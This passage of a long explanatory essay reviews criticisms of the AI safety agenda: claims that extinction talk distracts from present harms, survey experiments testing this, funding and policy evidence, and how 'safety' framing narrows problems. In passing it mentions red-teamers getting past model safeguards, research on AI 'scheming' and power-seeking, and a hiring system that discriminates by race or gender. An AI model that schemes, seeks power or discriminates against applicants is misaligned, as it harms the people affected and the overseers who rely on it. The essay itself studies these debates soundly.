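# Hidden costs and distorting effects of the AI safety agenda

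## The AI safety agenda and the charges against it

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from doing harm, above all severe harm from advanced systems. The AI safety agenda includes this research as well as the funding, advocacy and policy work that serve the same aim. It also includes a way of describing the problem that gives a central place to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

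As governments and companies took up the agenda, critics began to argue that it causes harm that its supporters never intended. Some say it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, or narrows what counts as a problem. Others say it serves the companies its supporters warn about, or speeds up the technology they fear. These claims are separate, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the others.

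### What safety researchers do

Some of the work is theoretical. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises a common argument that AI systems will become better at pursuing distant goals without human supervision, and that those goals may conflict with human interests, partly because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Much of the theoretical work is about whether that argument holds.

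Other researchers study models that exist now. Evaluators test whether a model can give instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Red-teamers pose as malicious users and try to get past the model's safeguards. Interpretability researchers trace the computation inside a model to learn how it turns input into output. Researchers also work on changing what models do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. For tasks too hard for people to judge directly, researchers are developing "scalable oversight". One such method is debate, in which another AI system challenges the model's answer and a human supervisor decides which side won.

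In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 as safety research. Of these, 72 per cent were on interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. Only 28 dealt mainly with biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, deception by models or methods for containing an untrustworthy system. The count probably understates work on these topics, because safety researchers often publish on preprint servers and blogs, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*.

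### Alignment and AI ethics

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers or users intend. AI ethics is a neighbouring research community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability, power and present harms. Present harms are those AI already causes or worsens, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploitative labour and pollution. The community grew out of studies of systems already in use, such as a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care.

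Alignment researchers and ethics researchers would ask different questions about a program that ranks job applicants. An alignment researcher would ask whether the program pursues the goal its developers intended or has learned a shortcut that scores well in training, and whether anyone could tell the difference. An ethics researcher would ask whose idea of a good applicant the goal reflects, who is disadvantaged by it, and where they can complain. A program can do exactly what its developers intended and still discriminate. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

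The two communities also tend to work apart. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers by keyword, mapped their co-authorship and found that 83 per cent of collaborations joined authors of the same category. By the same keyword measure, however, 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, so the separation is only partial. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found shared concerns, including transparency, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. They also found that the abstracts of safety papers in their sample have become more like those of ethics papers over the years, but they acknowledge that AI writing tools may have made all abstracts more alike.

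### From a small community to governments

Modern alignment research grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied its best-known thought experiment, in which a machine pursues its sole goal of making paperclips at humanity's expense. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) dates Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to 2012 and the Future of Life Institute to 2014, and lists a $10 million gift from Elon Musk to the latter for research on keeping AI beneficial. Conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in 2017 brought in more of the AI profession, and several thousand researchers signed the Asilomar principles, as *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) records.

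Most academics nonetheless regarded the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently, the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer. Much of the money came, and still comes, from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder. People with safety concerns also helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models.

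Two open letters brought AI safety to wide public attention in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to pause. Developers and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter also asked for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It has 31,810 signatures.

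The May letter was a single sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no policy demand, which made it easier to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. In the press release, but not in the statement, the organisers added that it was crucial to address harms people already feel.

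Governments acted soon afterwards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one of the main arguments for existential risk, cites the international summit that Britain convened in 2023 and SB 1047, a bill that the California legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. California enacted a different law on frontier AI in 2025. Concern had also spread among researchers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of power.

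### Three groups of critics

The first group gives priority to present harms. Three days after the pause letter began to circulate, Gebru, Bender and two co-authors (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" hides the companies responsible for exploited workers, stolen data and concentrated power. They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. This is overstated, since the letter mentions propaganda and job losses, but it does not mention the workers who filter a model's outputs or the artists whose work is used in training. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose their training data and model architectures and to be held accountable for what their products do. *Unsafe at any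 AUC* (2026) proposes reclaiming the word "safety" for harms that marginalised communities suffer now.

Opponents of regulation make a different complaint. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company favours rules with exemptions for smaller firms (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Matthew Petti makes a libertarian version of the argument in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), saying that fear of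 superintelligence is pushing the technology into the hands of an unaccountable monopoly and depriving the public of the means to understand it.

Finally, some safety researchers worry about their own field. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of what is now Coefficient Giving, calls AI safety a great cause to work in, yet puts his confidence that his actions do good at "worse than 51/49". He says this at the start of *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, a June 2026 post, where "net negative" means doing more harm than good once all effects are counted. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) takes a position close to this group's, wanting humanists to take over the lead from a movement too friendly with AI companies.

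Critics who prioritize present harms think the agenda leaves companies too free in what they do today. Opponents of regulation think it restricts companies too much. Some safety researchers worry that it may increase the danger it is meant to reduce. These complaints can conflict. A strict law requiring frontier labs to disclose their training data would meet one of Gebru's demands and confirm Sacks's fears. Many safety researchers see faster AI progress as a drawback, while Sacks, who worries about losing ground to China, would see it as a gain. Silva and Petti both trace the agenda to "TESCREAL", an acronym for a family of movements that runs from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism, but they draw opposite conclusions. Silva calls for regulation and evaluation accountable to Black communities, while Petti warns against would-be regulators.

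### Kinds of cost

An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative someone gives up. Transformer describes academics in language processing who took up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's internal workings step by step, partly because students needed advisers. The opportunity cost is the value of the research they would otherwise have done, however good their new work turns out to be.

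A side effect comes from the safety work itself, so it would occur even if a developer had an unlimited budget and gave up nothing else. For example, developers train models and filters to suppress toxic language, and several papers in Silva's sample show that these measures harm speakers of African American English in particular.

A distortion of judgement makes people worse at reading evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares studies of "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers do not share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that most safety researchers are sincerely worried about AI, and that worried people may see "rogue" intent in ambiguous behaviour. The paper leaves open that future models may scheme. The researchers' worry is a reason to expect bias, but measuring that bias would require giving the same transcripts to judges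 with no stake in the answer and comparing their readings with the researchers'.

### Four questions for testing a charge

Anyone who brings a charge against the agenda has four questions to answer:

1. By what mechanism does the harm come about?
2. Compared with what counterfactual? In other words, what would have happened without the safety work or the warning?
3. How large is the effect?
4. Does the cause lie in the research, in the way people frame the risk in public, or in someone else's use of either?

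Safety work can crowd out ethics work only if both draw on the same scarce resource, such as a budget, a committee's time or front-page space, and someone moves that resource from ethics to safety.

In Silva's figures, safety research rose from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, while ethics research stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Because the conferences were growing, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. A defender of the agenda can point out that ethics research did not shrink. A critic can answer that it would have grown much faster if safety had not absorbed the new interest in AI's dangers. The counts are compatible with both claims because they don't show how much ethics research would have grown without the safety boom.

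The same data can make an effect look large or small. Safety papers increased 38-fold, but from a base of 34, and in 2025 the two fields together accounted for about one in eight accepted papers. If ethics research lacks people, researchers outside both fields are a far larger pool to recruit from than safety researchers.

If a company cites the extinction statement while lobbying for a rule that shuts out its rivals, the lobbying is at fault. This doesn't show whether the statement was true or whether the research behind it was any good.

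Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to a laboratory for interpretability research, and a critic objects that the money might have paid for a study of bias in hiring software. If one committee divides a fixed budget, the mechanism is clear, because a grant to one project leaves less for others. The expected loss to bias research also depends on the counterfactual. If *p* is the probability that the money would otherwise have gone to bias research, the expected loss is *p* × $1 million. A foundation that has reserved the money for risks from advanced AI would probably have funded another safety project instead; if *p* is 0.05, the expected loss is $50,000. At a general science funder choosing between two finalists, *p* might be 0.8 and the expected loss $800,000.

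The dollar amount is only a proxy for the size of the loss. A study that gets a discriminatory product off the market is worth more than one that nobody reads, and interpretability tools may also help researchers find bias, which would reduce the loss. The cause of the loss depends on why the committee chose the laboratory's proposal. If it preferred that proposal, the research won the money on its merits. If the trustees had read the extinction statement and changed their priorities, the framing caused the loss. If a hiring-software company had paid for the grant to quiet its critics, the company would be at fault. Even with the loss of $800,000, the grant would be net negative only if the bias study was worth more than the interpretability research, and people who disagree about existential risk will disagree about that too.

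## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The most familiar charge against the AI safety agenda is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention or resources for present harms. It concerns how people frame risk in public more than the research itself. The claim is empirical: if concern about extinction has led legislators, editors or foundations to do less about discrimination or pollution, there should be evidence of this in their records. Critics and defenders have mostly argued the point without checking those records.

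### The critics' case

Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial from June 2023, argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the idea lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. A parliamentary committee that spends its morning asking a chief executive about extinction, for example, has less time to hear from people who lost their benefits to a faulty fraud detector.

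Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, looks for the shift in policy documents. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making in Europe. He points out that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 discuss the risks of AI without mentioning societal collapse. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the American AI companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril writes that some months afterwards she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

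The timing is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it. Kayser-Bril cites no document or witness that connects the speech with the later changes, and adding a new risk to a list does not require removing an old one. Counting the passages on discrimination in Commission papers before and after 2023 would be a better test.

Timnit Gebru's version of this argument is mainly about legal responsibility. In October 2026, after she had won a Right Livelihood Award, she said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei market their products as superintelligent when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", and that they lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. Someone harmed by a defective product can already sue its maker. On this view, talk of an unprecedented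 machine makes that remedy seem irrelevant, as well as taking up airtime. A month later, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she discussed the environmental toll of data centres with Duran (2026) and said that the centres aren't really necessary.

Critics renewed the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms in September 2026, after the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he did not say what anyone was supposed to do about it. Within days, Altman, Amodei and Musk joined the calls for a slowdown. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk a "highly convenient" way to avoid known harms, and noted that it came just as opposition to data centres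 and to AI in classrooms was growing. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argued that a constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse. The linguist Emily Bender had already told the BBC that the companies' warnings draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

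Some of these critics think the companies change the subject on purpose. The distraction hypothesis doesn't depend on that, because a sincere warning can crowd out other news as easily as a cynical one.

### The argument, premise by premise

These are opinion pieces and interviews, and they leave much of the reasoning unstated. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it as a formal argument, and Swoboda and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026. It has two premises:

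1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment; (b) technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation; (c) AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks; (d) political leaders aim their legislation at possible future developments.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

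The conclusion is that talk of extinction does distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask of each of the four effects whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would divert anything from present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that warnings caused the rise. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and frightened people. Some warnings concern the help that existing models might give someone making a biological weapon, rather than the kind of all-powerful machine Nature had in mind. Extra money could pay for work on both kinds of risk.

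Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and people from civil society also signed the extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates while playing down risks, so executives' influence more likely comes from money and power than from warnings about risk. They accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but attribute that lobbying to ordinary commercial interest.

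They doubt that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. In the same year, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted people to talk about danger. Frightening the public would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to ask for more of it. The point about regulation is a good one, but the two cases are weaker evidence, because Google could hardly have ignored that scandal and a company can emphasise distant dangers while keeping quiet about its own safety risks.

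Legislation offered firmer evidence that present harms were still getting attention. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has since made part of this evidence out of date, but it left the deepfake laws in place.

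They object to the second premise, arguing that all four effects could occur without distraction because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They concede that there will be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about present harms might prioritize removing bias and toxicity from training data, while one worried about extinction might think this useless.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the critics' claims are "largely unsupported". That seems a fair assessment of what critics had published, but it leaves the claims unproven rather than disproven. For some of the effects, Swoboda and colleagues have little more evidence against causation than the critics have for it. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

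### Where the attention comes from

The hypothesis doesn't need all four effects. A simpler argument is that institutions have limited attention, time and money, that talk of extinction takes up some of these resources, and that those resources would otherwise have gone to present harms, which therefore get less than they would have had. Nobody disputes the first two steps. People disagree about the third, because talk of extinction could just as well take attention from stories about property prices or weight-loss drugs.

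Defenders of the agenda compare extinction risk and present harms to police corruption and police incompetence. Hardly anyone complains that talk of one police problem distracts from the other, because newspapers don't have a fixed number of headlines for police problems, and readers who click on one story about bad policing will probably be shown more. Sceptics reply that the comparison assumes both problems are real. If newspapers were full of warnings that demons had possessed the police, a campaigner against corruption could reasonably call them a distraction, especially in an interview, where discussing demons would leave less time for corruption.

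Talk of extinction can also affect researchers' standing. When a broadcaster treats a safety researcher as the authority on AI, that researcher's views on other subjects gain credibility, and an ethics researcher who has called extinction a fantasy loses some. On this account, critics and defenders are competing more for status than for headlines, which would explain why their dispute is so much more bitter than others over priorities. It would also give the hypothesis a workable mechanism, close to Nature's second objection, in which present harms could lose influential advocates even while coverage of them grew.

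The share of attention given to present harms can fall while the total rises, and the two are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical example, a newspaper publishes 100 stories on AI in one year, all about present harms, and 160 the next, of which 120 are about present harms and 40 about extinction. The share of coverage on present harms falls from 100 to 75 per cent, but the number of stories about them rises by 20 per cent. Critics and defenders of talk about extinction could therefore both cite accurate figures to support their case.

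Neither figure measures distraction, which depends on what the newspaper would have published if nobody had mentioned extinction. If it would have run 130 stories on present harms, talk of extinction displaced ten of them. But if the extinction stories made editors more interested in AI generally, and the paper would otherwise have run only 110 stories on present harms, talk of extinction added ten.

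Even if talk of extinction were proven to draw attention away from present harms, that would not settle whether extinction deserves the attention. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answered the Nature editorial with a rule of risk management that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who were worried about its seals. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten eight billion people, Price suggests that the highest acceptable risk might be that of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Anyone who wants to set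 extinction aside must therefore be extremely confident, and he thinks Nature had not assembled the expertise to justify such confidence.

Critics often object that this kind of reasoning would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities researchers give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. He also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, given that decisions made now will limit the choices available later. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), the safety researchers Brauner and Chan similarly argued that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

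Price's rule is a good answer to anyone who says extinction deserves no attention. It is less useful against the claim that this attention is taken from present harms, since Price accepts that time and money are finite. But it does affect how much displacement a person would accept. If the risk of extinction is negligible, every hour spent on it is wasted, whether or not the hour came from work on bias. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent could accept a good deal of displacement and still think the trade-off worthwhile.

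### What the survey experiments found

The most direct test so far concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through the survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice.

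The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's were about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*.

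Participants then rated AI's risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed two things, so Study 2 asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three measures. The table gives the estimated effect of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested.

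| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
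| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Nearly all the ratings of immediate risks also rose slightly, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those risks. In Study 1, the rise in the capability ratings was clearly more than chance. In Study 3, participants generally rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

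The exception is the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points, or about 5 per cent of the scale's range. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and 69 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce three or four false positives on average even if no effect existed. Adjusted for the number of tests, the P value is 0.051, just above the threshold. It would be a mistake to dismiss a result this close, and it is the only finding in the direction the critics predicted.

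The fall did not reappear in Study 3, where the coefficient was +0.11. That figure and its P value imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which is compatible with a small fall but not with one of 0.42. However, Study 3 did not repeat Study 2 exactly. It had no British participants, and people rated every statement in each category, whereas those in Study 2 rated one.

Participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, even though they were told to suppose that the outcome had happened. Taken literally, their ratings mean that human extinction would have about as much impact as biased software. Some participants probably did not take the question literally, which makes the impact ratings, including the −0.42, harder to interpret.

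### What legislators, funders and editors do

Hoes and Gilardi make a good case that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, but their evidence doesn't extend to institutions. Legislators, editors and grant-makers have to choose which risks to attend to, whereas the researchers asked respondents about each risk in turn. Institutions also listen to lobbyists, donors and one another, so a committee could drop a hearing on discrimination even if the public cared about it as much as before. The experiments also measured opinions after one short exposure, while the critics are describing years of coverage.

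The evidence on institutions consists mostly of before-and-after comparisons. Swoboda and colleagues rely on an early analysis of search, follower and grant data from 2023, by someone who worked in AI governance and described his own views as closer to those of people worried about extinction. The analysis compares Google searches before and after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 for fourteen topics, including "algorithmic bias", "copyright", well-known ethics researchers and the organisations they work for. Search interest rose for eleven of the fourteen. Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, both prominent critics of extinction talk, also gained Twitter followers faster around the same time.

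Interest in AI in general was rising that year, so the analysis also used a simple causal model to separate the effect of extinction talk from that of the boom. For ten of the fourteen topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Searches for Bender rose with interest in extinction by 0.4 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and for "AI ethics" by 0.1. The model assumes that no hidden factor moved both kinds of search at once, which is unlikely to be true, so the estimates are weak evidence in either direction.

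The grants are easier to interpret. In August 2023, after the warnings, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute received $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms. That is close to what Coefficient Giving has granted for work on advanced AI since January 2024, though the foundations gave no timetable and may not pay everything they pledged.

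These figures rule out little beyond a sudden collapse in funding. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 money may reflect decisions made before the warnings. Ford was never likely to spend its civil-rights money on existential risk, and displacement is more plausible at a general science funder.

The evidence from policy is mixed. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to handle the latter issues. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, and compare it to a climate summit that gives global warming priority over habitat loss. Even so, a summit has a fixed number of sessions, so giving more to existential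 risk leaves fewer for present harms. Britain's AI Security Institute may be a clearer case of displacement, since it dropped bias from its remit in 2025.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI included both protections against bias and measures on dangerous capabilities. President Trump later rescinded the order, ending both, which suggests that their fate depended far more on who held office than on competition between them.

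The best later data on news coverage come from *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They collected online articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and used a language model to find and classify the harms described. The final set had 12,385 articles. The table shows the share of articles in three of these countries that mentioned each type of harm; one article can mention several.

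| Type of harm | United States | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3% | 36.8% | 28.9% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.5% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% |
| Safety failures and limitations | 20.0% | below 20.0% | below 20.0% |

The last row includes extinction by runaway AI, but also much more ordinary failures. In that category, left-leaning American outlets mostly reported that AI systems were unreliable, while right-leaning ones wrote more about mass harm and loss of control. Extinction therefore accounts for only part of a fifth of the American articles, which is evidence against the idea that it had taken over the news. But Allaham and colleagues pooled nearly three years of coverage, so their figures can't show whether present harms received a smaller share of it after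 the spring of 2023. They could also retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, and their data end almost two years before the surge of September 2026.

In Silva's counts, academic publications on present harms increased, though those on the newer subject grew faster. The invented newspaper followed the same pattern.

### What moves the public to act

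*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that warnings of extinction mostly don't grip people, though critics and defenders both tend to assume they do. In October 2025, the researchers asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would do most to get them to act, for example by writing to their representative or adding their name to a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. The researchers used these choices to rank all 18 messages.

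Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, it was the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Because the method forces a choice, it can show that a message about jobs beats one about extinction, but not that either would get anybody to write a letter. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

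Google searches show a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

If so few people respond to talk of extinction, it can't be drawing many away from other causes. Editors and ministers may still give it time that could have gone to a more persuasive subject. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and communications organisations, want protection against catastrophic risk. They advise fellow campaigners to talk about jobs and children, hoping to build support for rules that would also cover catastrophe. A campaign that followed this advice would direct attention to present harms.

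The American elections of November 2026 were a test outside the survey panel. Opponents of data centres won nearly all the local ballot measures on the subject, less than two months after Coxon's warning and the executives' calls for a slowdown. If fear of extinction had been taking energy from campaigns against present harms, the loss might have been visible in these results.

The result is evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis, that talk of extinction leaves no attention for anything else. It is weaker evidence about milder forms. The campaigns were well under way before September. In an interview that Qureshi recorded on 4 June, the writer Jasmine Sun was already describing protests and votes against data centres. Opponents might have won by more, or in more places, without the September warnings. The warnings might equally have helped them, because people who fear superintelligence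 have an extra reason to vote against data centres, but we can't tell from the votes what motivated them.

A ballot measure, like a questionnaire, puts a single present harm in front of people for a decision, so nothing else can crowd it out. Problems compete for attention earlier, when campaigners, reporters and officials decide which ones to take up. Neighbours of a planned data centre will notice the noise and the water bill. People wrongly rejected by a hiring program live all over the country and often don't know it happened, so their problem depends much more on a journalist or legislator choosing to look into it.

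## How the safety agenda narrows what counts as a problem

Narrowing changes which harms, experts and remedies people treat as relevant. Unlike distraction, it can happen while total attention grows. If AI policy has come to mean preventing catastrophe, a journalist or legislator who looks into a faulty hiring program may not see it as an AI policy problem.

Suppose a ministry replaces a ten-person office for AI and society with a fifty-person AI safety office. The new staff test models for help with weapons and don't take complaints about hiring software. The ministry now has five times as many people working on the dangers of AI, but a wrongly rejected applicant has nowhere to complain. A public opinion survey like Hoes and Gilardi's would not measure this loss.

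Which harms are recognised, which experts are consulted and which remedies are chosen can also change independently. A government might keep bias on its list of harms but consult only computer scientists about it, or consult widely and then pay only for technical fixes.

### The rejected applicant

Deepak P. (2024) argues in *AI Safety* that the word "safety" itself helps narrow what counts as a problem. He wrote soon after Britain's 2023 AI summit, President Biden's executive order and the founding of British and American safety institutes, and asked what the people behind these efforts meant by "safe". They might mean that a program works as its developers expect, which is a matter of ordinary software testing, or that it resists attackers, which is cybersecurity. They might also mean that it does nothing undesirable, but he argues that in practice this covers only visible harm.

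Deepak P. gives the example of a person whose job application an AI system rejects for reasons that track race or gender without naming them. Nobody told the system to look for every such correlation, so missing one is not a bug, and nobody has hacked it. He calls the harm a misalignment, because the system has not absorbed the public consensus against discrimination. The system can therefore pass every test for bugs and break-ins, and its maker can sell it as safe. The applicant has to notice the discrimination and usually has to prove it. If the system gives no reasons for its decisions, she has nothing to base a complaint on.

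The argument depends on the premise that safety, as governments and companies use the word, doesn't require transparency. Deepak P. says transparency could cover the code and training data, the objectives a developer has built in, such as profit, and the reasons for each decision. Biden's order required developers to share safety results with the government, but the applicant would learn nothing from that. Developers also have a motive to withhold this information, since disclosure costs money and can embarrass them.

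This describes the official announcements of late 2023 fairly, but the research less so. Interpretability is one of the three topics that make up most of Silva's safety papers, and "misalignment" is the safety researchers' own word. Even so, an engineer wants a different explanation from the one an applicant needs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the two literatures and found that ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold somebody accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. An engineer might use interpretability tools to find and remove the bias before release, but if she misses it, the applicant is no better informed.

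A tester may be able to detect harm that the applicant can't see. An auditor could send the program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rejection rates, without looking inside the program. The idea of safety doesn't rule out such a test, but a company that only has to show that its product resists hackers has little reason to pay for one.

### Safety language and the EU AI Act

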